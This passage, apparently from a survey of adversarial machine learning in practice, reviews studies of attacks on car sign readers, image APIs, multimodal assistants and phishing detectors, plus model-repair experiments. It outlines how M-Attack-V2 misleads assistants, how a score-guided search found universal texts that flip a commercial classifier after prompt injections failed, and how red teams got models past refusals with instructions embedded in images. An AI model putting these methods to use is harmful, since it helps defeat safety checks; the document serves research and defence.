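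The researchers tested hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign stop the car from noticing it. They chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that had already transferred between models in physical tests. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them. The rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better on the models that the original papers had attacked. The researchers then used two public object detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, as surrogates to compute each attack, and put the printed stickers on a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. They made three drives past the sign for each of the 30 combinations of five functions, three attacks and two detectors.

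| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations tried on cars | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 10 | 1 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10 | 1 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 10 | 0 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 30 | 2 |

The cars recognised every unaltered sign. Two of the 30 combinations succeeded on all three drives and the other 28 failed on all three, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. In both successes, the stickers hid the stop sign from the car that reads both kinds of sign. The same stickers failed on the other car that reads stop signs.

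The published success rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had the highest rate and had fooled a commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars here. RP2, which had the lowest rate, produced one of the two successes. The manufacturer of the vulnerable car learned of a serious, repeatable fault, but nobody could have predicted from the earlier papers which car would have it.

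Three drives are a small sample for judging a single combination. A sticker that fails all three times could still have a true success rate as high as 63%. The 84 failures together are stronger evidence. If each of the 28 combinations had worked 10% of the time, independently on each drive, the chance of every drive failing would be about one in 7,000.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure seems too high because it counts every car that five brands sold that year. The researchers tested only one model from each of four brands, and a brand's other models may use different cameras or software.

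### How a car remembers a sign

To investigate the failures, Wang and colleagues parked each car and showed it a sign for one to three seconds. They then hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds and drove past where it had been. In every run, three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detected object in memory for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

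It is sensible for a car to store a sign it has detected and act on it later, because a new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards. The three cars that read speed limits displayed the new limit only as they drove past the sign. Since one detection is enough for the car to store a sign, stickers meant to hide it must work at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a false sign, such as a poster that the car misclassifies as a stop sign, needs to work only once.

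Suppose the car has $m$ separate moments at which it could detect a sign. Let $p$ be the chance that stickers hide a real sign at any one moment, and $q$ the chance that a poster passes for a sign. If the moments are independent,

$$\Pr(\text{sign stays hidden})=p^m,\qquad \Pr(\text{false sign appears})=1-(1-q)^m$$

If stickers hide a sign with 90% probability at each of 20 moments, the sign stays hidden throughout $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of approaches. A poster with a 10% chance of producing a false sign at each moment does so at least once on $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, of approaches. A tester who scored single images would rate the stickers as excellent and the poster as nearly useless, but the poster is far more effective against this car.

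The moments are not really independent, since two images taken a twentieth of a second apart are almost identical. If all 20 moments succeeded or failed together, the rates would go back to 90% and 10%. The real rates are presumably somewhere between these and the rates for independent moments. In the road tests, each combination either always worked or never did, which suggests that the outcome depended mostly on the car and the stickers rather than on chance at each moment.

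The number of moments is also uncertain. It is roughly

$$m=\frac{d}{v\,t}$$

where $d$ is the distance at which the car can first read the sign, $v$ is its speed and $t$ is the time it needs to register a sign. Over 30 metres at 30 mph, $m$ is about 2 if registering a sign takes one second and about 45 if it takes a twentieth of a second. Wang and colleagues established only that one second is enough.

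The test cars travelled at 5 mph, the limit on the car-park roof, so they had six times as long to detect each sign as they would at 30 mph. If a car had 20 chances to detect a sign at 5 mph, it would have only about three at 30 mph, and the stickers in the example would succeed about 70% of the time instead of 12%. The road tests may therefore understate how well hiding attacks would work in traffic. They also took place only on sunny afternoons, so they don't show how well the attacks work in rain or at night.

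Wang and colleagues used a version of this formula to recalculate the success rates of the three attacks on stop signs. They measured how often each attack worked at various distances, then averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and registering times of up to one second. The table shows white-box results, from the models on which the researchers computed the attacks.

| Attack | Average success on single images | Estimated success over a whole approach |
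|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

An attack can fail because it works poorly at one range of distances. RP2 hid the sign in nearly every image taken from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres. On six other models that the attacks had not used, the attacks succeeded on average in 39.1% of single images but in only an estimated 12.6% of approaches to the sign.

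That last figure is fairly close to the 6.67% measured on real cars, and Wang and colleagues suggest that sign memory may be a major reason for the low rate. It can't be the only reason, because all six combinations also failed on the fourth car, which reads only stop signs and showed no such memory. Both successes were on a car that does remember signs. Some of the cars may have better models, or models that differ more from the surrogates, but outsiders can't check this.

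### False signs

The formula predicts that false-sign attacks work better than hiding attacks, even when the two succeed equally often on single images. SIB comes in both versions. In white-box tests, its hiding version worked on about three times as many single images as its false-sign version, but its estimated success rate over a whole approach was 45.1%, compared with 87.6% for the false-sign version. On models that the attack had not used, the estimates were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for false signs.

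A later trial on real cars fits this prediction. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti but that a sign-recognition system classifies as a stop sign or a 5 km/h limit. They used YOLOv5's gradients to adjust the generator, then printed the images as posters 60 centimetres wide. On two commercial cars, with ten drives per scenario, the posters succeeded 97% of the time.

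Sign memory probably helped, but the attack also transferred between detectors much better than SIB. In a simulated comparison on eight detectors, the attack fooled them on 82.7% of images on average, compared with 17.0% for SIB's false sign. SIB's sign fooled the detector used to compute it on 98.6% of images, but none of the others on more than 20.4%. The high success rate on cars therefore doesn't show how much sign memory contributed.

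These trials recorded which signs the cars' systems recognised, not whether the cars would then brake. Ma and colleagues studied braking in a driving simulator, where their false stop signs caused an unnecessary emergency stop in every run and the older attacks never did. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time had no effect on a complete driving system, which also tracked objects and planned the car's movements. The paper also cites a pattern on the road surface that made a lane-keeping system leave its lane before a driver could react. A wrong sign on the dashboard is a failure of the sign-reading function and may be serious for a driver who relies on the display, but it does not establish how the car would drive.

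### Online image services

Image-labelling services are easier to test than cars because anyone can send them thousands of pictures. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked services from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba, using 180 combinations of surrogate model, training data and attack method. The attacks did poorly on average, though some combinations worked consistently.

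Several rules from laboratory studies did not hold on these services. Simpler surrogates were not reliably better, and no network design consistently produced the best attacks. As in the laboratory studies, however, attacks that took a single gradient step transferred better than attacks that took many. A many-step attack fits its surrogate more closely, which can make it less effective on other models.

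Mao and colleagues also had to decide what counts as an error, because these services return several labels at once. Amazon's service labelled one picture of a baseball "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. All three are right, but a test that checked only the top label would count the answer as a failure.

### Pictures sent to AI assistants

Success is harder still to judge when the product replies in free text. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced M-Attack-V2, which makes an assistant describe one picture as though it were another. An attacker might start with a photograph of a lighthouse and choose a picture of a dog as the target. The attack alters the photograph slightly until the surrogate models represent it much as they represent the dog picture. The attacker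 then sends the altered photograph to a commercial model and asks what it shows.

The surrogates were four versions of CLIP, the model AdaVision uses to match pictures with descriptions. The earlier M-Attack compared a random crop of the source picture with a random crop of the target at each step. Zhao and colleagues found that gradients from successive steps pointed in almost unrelated directions, even when the crops overlapped heavily. The surrogates divide a picture into a fixed grid of patches, so moving the crop slightly changes what falls inside each patch.

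M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from ten crops at every step. If the errors in the ten gradients were unrelated, averaging would cut the error variance to a tenth. It also uses two extra images similar to the target and carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps. Together, these changes raised the cosine similarity between successive gradients from near zero to about 0.2.

The table gives success rates on six commercial models. Each pixel value could change by up to 16 levels out of 255, except in the last column, where the limit was 4.

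| Model | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, limit of 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 52% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 97% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 88% | 20% |

An attack counted as a success if an AI judge gave the reply a similarity score above the lenient threshold of 0.3. The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models under attack. Zhao and colleagues also counted how many keywords, chosen by people to describe the target picture, matched each reply. GPT-6 Astra's replies matched at least half the keywords for 50% of the pictures and all the keywords for 20%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 88% and 48%. The 60% success rate on GPT-6 Astra therefore includes many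 replies that only partly resembled the target.

The rates also vary between runs. Two comparisons with the same limit on pixel changes gave 76% and 58% for GPT-6 Luna, so the larger test, with 1,000 pairs, is more reliable.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether people could spot the altered pictures. Participants identified 42% of those with changes of up to 16 levels and wrongly flagged about 2% of the originals. Lowering the limit to 8 levels reduced detection to 27%, but it also reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-6 Astra to 44%.

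These success rates are also lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve. When Zhao and colleagues added two models of other types to the four surrogates, success against the unchanged commercial models rose from 60% to 73% for GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

M-Attack-V2 succeeded at least 96% of the time against OpenAI's older GPT-5, though that result used a different judge. OpenAI's newer models therefore seem harder to fool. The improvement could come from the model itself or from processing applied to images before they reach it.

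Processing of that kind can greatly reduce an attack's success. In tests on older models, Zhao and colleagues first passed the altered pictures through a program that adds noise and then reconstructs the image. A light version reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-4o to 72%, and a heavy version reduced it to 7%. Ordinary JPEG compression barely helped, leaving it at 97%. A company could therefore protect its product without making the underlying model more robust, although the heavy version comes close to generating a new picture and would probably lose details that users need.

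All these tests used the companies' public developer APIs. A chatbot's own app may process pictures differently or add other instructions, so attacks on it could succeed more or less often.

### A commercial decision model

An attacker can target a text product without a surrogate model if the product returns scores. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) attacked Jev, a language model that TypeSafe sells for making quick decisions. A developer writes a question with a fixed set of answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer. A hotel chain could ask whether a review complains about noise. Jev receives the question and the review in separate fields, so a guest can write anything in the review but can't change the question.

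Liu and colleagues first tried prompt injections, instructions hidden in the content that a model is supposed to judge. They used well-known kinds, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions and a forged copy of Jev's answer. The task was to decide whether an email mentioned a course on machine learning. In 10,240 paired tests, each comparing an email with and without an injection, no injection changed a correct answer.

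The tests repeated a limited set of fixed texts, so they show only that Jev resists those particular injections on that task.

The researchers then used Jev's probabilities to guide a search. The search added a short text to the end of a document, made many small random changes to the words of that text, and kept the versions that raised the probability of the wrong answer. It was much like the Square attack on images. The added text could not contain words related to the question's subject, so the correct answer stayed the same. On emails, a search of 2,000 queries took about two minutes and cost about ten cents.

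They tried this on nine collections of documents, including news articles, patents and court decisions. From each they took 20 documents that Jev had classified correctly and confidently. The search changed the answer on 58 of the 180 documents (32%). Jev's probabilities vary slightly from one query to the next, but 50 of the 58 wrong answers recurred in at least six of ten repeats. Most successes came after more than 1,000 queries, and the number was still rising when the searches ended, so a longer search would probably find more.

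Liu and colleagues next looked for a single text that would work on a whole collection of documents, the equivalent of a universal trigger. They scored each candidate by its average effect on ten documents and added the best one to documents that the search had not used. One text per collection changed the answer on 114 of 264 unseen documents (43%), while a neutral note changed none.

On a collection of encyclopedia entries, searching one document at a time succeeded on only 5% of targets, while the shared text succeeded on 63% of unseen documents. The separate searches had evidently missed texts that would have worked. A tester who ran only those searches would have concluded that Jev was robust on encyclopedia entries.

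Some texts also worked on other questions. When each text was tried on the other collections, 72 pairings in all, the average success rate was 18%. But the text found using full-length research papers changed 90% to 100% of answers in five other collections.

This weakness is serious but hard to call a bug, because the effect depends on particular words in a particular order, which ordinary users are unlikely to write by accident. When Liu and colleagues removed or rearranged parts of the texts, no variant changed more than 4% of answers overall. The search found these texts without gradients, and since TypeSafe does not release Jev's weights, outsiders can't measure how much more a gradient attack would find.

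The results apply to Jev rather than to the products businesses build with it. Someone who sends a review to the hotel chain does not see Jev's probabilities and may not learn which answer it gave. But anyone can buy access to Jev, search for a text that causes a wrong answer, and put that text in a review. The attacker would have to guess the chain's question or rely on a text that works across questions. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to TypeSafe before publishing them. A business that uses Jev would still need to run the search on its own question and check whether a wrong answer changes what its product does.

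## Records of what real attackers and red teams do

The researchers who made cars misread signs and made Jev misjudge emails were trying to cause those failures. Criminals want money or access, and they can use tricks too simple for researchers to publish. Evidence about their methods comes from security companies' data, collections of malicious web pages, and surveys of people who build machine-learning systems. Professional red teams, who imitate attackers to find weaknesses, provide further evidence.

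### Phishing pages that a detector found uncertain

At a seminar on machine-learning security in July 2022, some attendees from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of this. One of their sources was a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate a known company's website to steal passwords or card details.

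Apruzzese and colleagues report that in July 2022 one detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts then had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined 100 of the others and found tricks that have been around for decades, such as stretching, cropping or blurring a company's logo. They found no sign that anyone had used gradients.

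Most of these failures are closer to bugs than to adversarial examples, because the detector had never learned to handle pages of that kind. But the sample could have missed the most effective attacks. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that scores pages by how closely they resemble the websites of well-known brands. It blocks pages with high scores, passes those with low scores, and sends only those in between to an expert. If an attacker altered a page enough to give it a very low score, no expert would see it.

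The sample was also small. Even if the 100 pages were chosen at random and the researchers could recognise every gradient attack, they could plausibly have found none with a true rate as high as about 3%. If they could recognise only half of such attacks, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the claim in their title, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". Their conference poster ends with "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients… but we cannot prove it (yet)!" On the poster, they also call for research on how to recognise adversarial examples after an attack.

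### Spam filters and a phishing contest

The same paper describes Facebook's four-layer spam defence. The early layers block attacks that involve many attempts, including those that rely on repeated queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system combines the results of several layers and does not respond immediately, so spammers may not know which of their actions caused a block.

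This makes it hard to use an attack like HopSkipJump, which needs a clear answer to each of thousands of queries. An attack that fools the model can still fail because of the system around it, as with the cars that stored signs in memory. The architecture explains why spammers would have trouble using such attacks, but we can't tell from it what they tried.

A 2021 contest compares methods more directly. Teams altered phishing pages to get them past black-box detectors, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of web pages and phishing. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* describes one hand-made solution that hid a page's code among ordinary prose so that its mix of characters looked natural. This solution got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

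The scoring favoured this approach because estimating gradients from outputs would have taken many queries. Criminals may care more about time. The winning team used the fewest queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team was the first. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that comparisons of attacks should include people's time as well as queries.

### Seven detectors and 451,000 phishing sites

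Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of real evasions, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They collected 451,514 phishing sites that imitated 270 brands and were reported between July 2021 and July 2023. They gave seven detectors with public code the same information about brands, then tested them on these sites.

The table shows results for six of them. The seventh, DynaPhish, searches the web for each page, so the researchers tested it on only 4,190 sites, of which it caught 22%. False alarms are the share of 2,500 snapshots of legitimate sites that a detector flagged as phishing. For the last column, the researchers examined 1,000 missed pages per detector by hand. They could not identify exactly why the two detectors that compare whole screenshots missed pages.

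| Detector | Caught, known brands | Caught, all brands | False alarms | Misses with a visible difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 66.2% | 52.7% | 0% | 55.5% |
| Phishpedia | 88.0% | 70.5% | 16.2% | 73.6% |
| Involution | 84.8% | 66.7% | 4.0% | 76.0% |
| PhishZoo | 86.4% | 86.3% | 93.9% | 35.1% |
| VisualPhishNet | 40.6% | 41.3% | 13.5% | – |
| EMD | 31.3% | 30.3% | 26.4% | – |

PhishZoo's high detection rate means little, because PhishZoo also flagged nearly every legitimate site. PhishIntention, Phishpedia and Involution all did much worse when the test included brands missing from their reference lists. This gap in coverage is an ordinary bug, and a phisher can exploit it just by imitating a less common brand.

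Outdated logos were the most common visible difference for PhishIntention and Phishpedia, accounting for 15% and 19% of the examined misses. In other cases the logo was missing, had a new colour or background, or appeared next to extra text. A phisher may have chosen an old logo to avoid detection or simply copied an old page. Either way, the detector's reference list lacked the logo. When Ji and colleagues added newer and older logos to the list, Phishpedia's detection rate on known brands rose from 74.5% to 88.0%.

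Some missed pages had logos that looked much like the real ones. Of the 377 PhishIntention misses where it had correctly located such a logo, all but 28 failed a different check, such as whether the page asked for login details. For Phishpedia, 206 cases remained after the researchers removed failures of this kind, most with similarity scores between 0.6 and the detection threshold of 0.83.

Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers may be deliberately keeping logos convincing to people while lowering their scores. The scores do not show whether this was deliberate, because a slightly different copy of a logo could also score below the threshold by accident.

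### Visible edits compared with computed ones

Ji and colleagues then altered logos themselves, on pages from 110 brands. They made 13 kinds of visible edit and computed subtle changes with five attack methods, including the gradient sign attack and projected gradient descent. The next table shows how often two detectors caught the altered pages when the web address was a misspelling of the brand's real one.

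| Logo on the page | PhishIntention | Phishpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 23.9% | 67.7% |
| Visible edits, all 13 kinds | 18.6% | 53.0% |
| – removed | 0.8% | 11.4% |
| – new colour | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| – blurred | 9.2% | 32.2% |
| – rotated | 22.8% | 65.9% |
| Computed changes, all five methods | 21.0% | 58.7% |
| – projected gradient descent | 20.0% | 58.3% |

On average, the visible edits lowered detection more than the computed changes did, and the best visible edits lowered it far more. An attacker who deleted the logo could get past Phishpedia nearly nine times in ten without knowing any machine learning.

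But this does not show that gradients are weak against these detectors, because the experiment measured transfer attacks, in which the researchers computed each altered logo on one model and used it on others. An attacker with Phishpedia's own weights might do much better. The computed changes also had to be subtle, while a visible edit could remove the whole logo.

A phisher also has to fool the person who opens the page. Ji and colleagues checked 500 altered images by hand to make sure the edits were not obvious, but they did not run a user study.

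### Whether people notice

Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people screenshots of 18 real phishing pages that had got past part of a commercial detector, along with two legitimate pages. They did not mention phishing. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each screenshot showed a popular brand's page. The average was about 4 for the phishing pages and about 4.5 for the first five pages. People with a strong interest in computing were no more suspicious than others at the start.

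These results do not apply to evasive phishing pages in general. The researchers chose the 18 pages from hundreds, most of which were poorly made, and showed the most convincing ones first. The study also included no ordinary phishing pages for comparison.

In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) told 470 people in the United States to look for phishing and showed each person 15 pages. Participants recognised 51% of ordinary phishing pages and 63% of real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector. The evasive pages came from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had examined.

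Yuan and colleagues also altered pages in four ways that fooled their own detector. People recognised 85% of the pages with added typing errors, but only 50% to 56% of those with extra images at the bottom, a visible password or a new background. Few participants noticed what had changed; only 3 of 89 usable comments on pages with a new background mentioned it.

An attacker can therefore gain from an evasive page even if it deceives a smaller share of the people who see it. In this study, ordinary phishing pages deceived 49% of viewers and the real evasive ones 37%. If a detector let through 30% of ordinary pages and 90% of evasive ones, then out of 100 attempts to reach a victim, the ordinary page would deceive about 15 people and the evasive page about 33. The real numbers would differ, because people who are not looking for phishing are easier to deceive.

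A phisher gains little from making changes invisible, as gradient attacks on images usually do, if most people overlook a new background anyway.

### Microsoft's red team

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. One of the paper's eight lessons is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". In the team's experience, basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based methods, and sometimes better.

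A red team tested a model that takes images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the same kind of instruction appeared as text in an image. In another operation, the team combined several hand-written prompts to make an application run code that extracted private user data. This attack depended on the application's other software, which a gradient attack on the language model alone would not have covered.

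Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that hand-written prompts for getting past a chatbot's safeguards circulate much more widely in online forums than strings found by GCG, a gradient-based method.

This is useful evidence from a team with experience of many products, but it is not a controlled comparison. The report gives no success rates for simple and gradient-based methods on the same products, so it does not show how many failures the simple methods missed. The team aims to imitate realistic attacks, so it has a reason to try simple methods first. The report also cites the study by Apruzzese and colleagues for its statement about real attackers, so the two sources are not fully independent on that point. The operations it describes ended in 2024, before the current generation of products.

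The red team imitates both attackers who cause failures and ordinary users who run into them by accident. It mostly works with the complete product.

### Surveys and incident databases

Surveys could reveal attacks that companies have not made public. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Some reported evasion attacks, which alter an input to cause an error, or poisoning attacks, which tamper with the training data. Respondents seemed more concerned about ordinary security problems, such as stolen resources and poor access control.

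A report of evasion does not show whether the attacker used gradients. Grosse and colleagues found that respondents often confused accidental failures with deliberate ones, so a reported evasion may not even have been an attack. Many respondents may also have overlooked attacks, since fewer than a third said they knew about adversarial machine learning.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports that 22 of 25 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and that most of their security engineers could not detect or respond to attacks on those systems.

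More recent evidence is thin. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The sample is too small to settle either point, and concern about attacks does not show how often they happen.

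Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. They found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. Their 2022 search does not cover later incidents.

The claim is still made in at least one field, network intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the study by Apruzzese and colleagues to say that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. It adds that intruders normally cannot see such a system's gradients or query it, and that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model. These are good reasons to expect few gradient attacks on networks, but the paper does not report a new search for evidence of them.

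### How much the missing records prove

An attack enters the record only if someone notices it, works out how it was done and publishes the result. Suppose that attackers carried out 1,000 gradient attacks, that victims correctly identified 1% of them, and that they published 10% of those. The expected number of public records would be

$$1000\times 0.01\times 0.10 = 1$$

If the cases were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of no record. Nobody knows the real rates, but they could easily be this low. A company that learns its detector missed a page sees only the page and the score. An expert can spot a stretched logo immediately but might mistake a slight change to the pixels for image compression. The records therefore probably overstate the share of simple attacks.

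Even so, simple attacks are very likely the most common kind. The contest, the experiments on logos and Microsoft's operations all show that they work, and an attacker has no reason to pay more for the same result. The cost of one success is roughly

$$\text{cost per success}=\frac{\text{cost of one attempt}}{\text{chance that it works}}$$

Suppose a hand-made edit costs \$1 and works 30% of the time, while a computed attack costs \$10 and works 90% of the time. Each success costs about \$3.30 by hand and \$11 by computation, so attackers will edit by hand. If the defender repairs the detector so that hand-made edits work only 5% of the time, each success by hand costs \$20, and the computed attack becomes cheaper. Defenders could not have predicted this change from a record of attacks on the old detector.

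Better tools could have the same effect. If software reduced the cost of a computed attack to \$2, one success would cost about \$2.20, cheaper than editing by hand even against the unrepaired detector. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that building a tool that can produce varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature costs more than the optimisation itself.

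Part of that work is now available ready-made. The security company Dreadnode documents attacks on image and text classifiers that users can run, including HopSkipJump, Square and TextFooler. Defenders use such tools to test their own systems, but the techniques work equally well for attackers. The search that fooled Jev took little computing time, which shows that computation is no longer much of an obstacle where a product returns scores.

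An attacker could use Square or TextFooler, which need no gradients, and the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", would still be correct. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) gives a similar example for malicious files, in which the attacker tries random changes and keeps the best instead of using gradients to choose which to try. Evidence that attackers avoid gradients is therefore weaker evidence that they avoid automated search.

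### Why defenders test worst cases anyway

Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Records of past attacks can't show whether it will withstand new ones. A white-box test may show the defender a weakness before an outsider finds an easier way to exploit it. It can also show whether a product is safe only because its weights are secret, which matters if the weights leak or attackers can build a good surrogate model.

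Apruzzese and colleagues accept that worst-case research is valuable, but want developers to consider costs. A defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge can be worthwhile, since those attackers are more common. A company that spent its whole budget resisting invisible changes to logos, while its detector missed pages with no logo, would protect few of its users.

How much effort to put into worst cases depends on how much harm one failure can do. A spam filter's developers can block a new trick after they see it and accept that some messages got through. But if a single successful attack could expose a hospital's patient records, waiting for the first recorded attack would be a poor policy, even if simple attacks remain far more common.

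## Repair experiments: what happens when models are trained on the failures found

Repairing a model is also a way to check what a tester found. If the hotel chain's classifier misreads negated sentences because of a single fault, training it on 50 of them should also reduce its errors on negated sentences outside that set. If it improves only on those 50, it has probably memorised them, and the tester has learned little about the cause.

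A repair can also create new errors. The classifier might learn to call every sentence containing "not" positive, which would fix "not bad" and break "not good". A useful experiment therefore tests the repaired model on new cases of the same kind, on similar cases with different answers, and on ordinary inputs.

### Test, fix and retest

Ribeiro and Lundberg tried to repair two versions of RoBERTa, one that judges sentiment and one that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. They scored both with published CheckList tests, grouped by topic, and counted a topic as failing if the model got more than 20% of its cases wrong. Before the repair, the question model failed 22 of 53 topics and the sentiment model failed 11 of 39.

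For each model, the researchers picked six topics with high failure rates and made repair data in two ways. The simpler way was to take 50 examples per topic from the CheckList tests. The other was to start with five examples and use AdaTest to find failures, train the model on them, and repeat with the retrained model until new failures became hard to find. This took about three rounds and produced an average of 42 tests per topic for the question model, compared with about four rounds and 56 tests for the sentiment model. Half of the data in each training run came from the model's original training set, to preserve its existing abilities.

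The sentiment model shows why the retest matters. It had labelled neutral statements about immigration, such as "I am for refugee immigration", as negative. After one round of training it got these right, but it called almost every statement about immigration neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". Training on the new errors as well fixed both problems. After the question model learned that becoming "more patient" means the same as becoming "less irritable", it also treated "more British" as meaning the same as "less American".

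In most runs, training on the AdaTest data fixed the chosen topics and some others without breaking any. Training on the CheckList data often broke topics the model had passed before, and results were similar with up to 500 examples per topic. Training on data from only the first round of AdaTest also tended to break topics, so repeated testing seems to matter more than sentence variety.

Training the question model on about 250 AdaTest examples from all six topics fixed 11 topics and broke none, so at least five of the fixed topics were not in the training set. Training on thousands of examples from Polyjuice, a tool that generates altered versions of existing sentences, fixed two topics and broke one. These counts show only which topics crossed the 20% threshold, so a "fixed" topic may still contain many failures.

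The next table shows accuracy on other test sets after training on all six topics.

| Test set | Before repair | CheckList data | AdaTest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, usual test set | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Questions, pairs with scrambled words | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment, usual test set | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Sentiment, harder test set | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

The AdaTest repairs lowered scores by about one percentage point on the usual test sets and raised them by five to nine points on the harder ones. The repaired question model still did little better than chance on scrambled pairs.

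A software company's team also tried the loop on a model that spots tasks in emails and meeting notes. According to Microsoft, where AdaTest was developed, the team had already spent three months on the model, running CheckList tests and adding data written by GPT-3. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real tasks found with the share of flagged items that are real tasks, was 0.66 out of 1 on new data. About four hours with AdaTest raised it to 0.77, and a second data set showed a similar gain. This is only one team, but it had already looked for bugs and tried to fix them with the same language model AdaTest used. Microsoft adds that the loop can't guarantee no other shortcut remains.

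### Repairing groups of images

Gao and colleagues repaired an image classifier by training it on 600 pictures, 20 from each of 30 groups found with AdaVision. The groups covered six kinds of object and included bananas on kitchen worktops and witches flying on brooms. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy on 600 pictures of the same six kinds of object, found with plain descriptions such as "an image of a banana".

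| Pictures tested | Before repair | Plain pictures | AdaVision pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures from the 30 groups | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| The same groups, from Google's image search | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Other failing groups of the six objects | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| Similar scenes with different correct answers | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet, all labels | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

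The repair removed about two thirds of the failures in the 30 groups, and it worked nearly as well on pictures from a different source. Training on plain pictures produced about half of the 18.6-point gain, so finding the right groups added only about nine points.

The researchers used the similar scenes to check whether the repaired classifier had learned new shortcuts. It had mistaken bananas on worktops for microwaves, so they made sure that it still recognised real microwaves in kitchens. The repair also reduced failures it had not targeted, such as errors on curling brooms on ice, which suggests that some of the failure groups share a cause and shouldn't count as separate bugs.

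The experiment covered six of ImageNet's 1,000 labels and one round of repair on a very large model. Gao and colleagues warn that smaller models may forget more when retrained. Repairing object detectors takes more work, because a tester who marks a missed bicycle as a failure still has to draw its correct position before the detector can learn from the picture.

### Training against an attack

Adversarial training does something similar to AdaTest's loop automatically, at every step of training. Mądry and colleagues express it as a minimum over the model's weights $\theta$ of a maximum over permitted changes $r$:

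$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+r),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attack. For each training image $x$ with correct label $y$, projected gradient descent searches for the change of at most $\epsilon$ that raises the loss $L$ most. The minimum outside is ordinary training, except that the model $f_\theta$ learns from the attacked images. Each weight update changes which images fool the model, so the attack has to run again on every batch.

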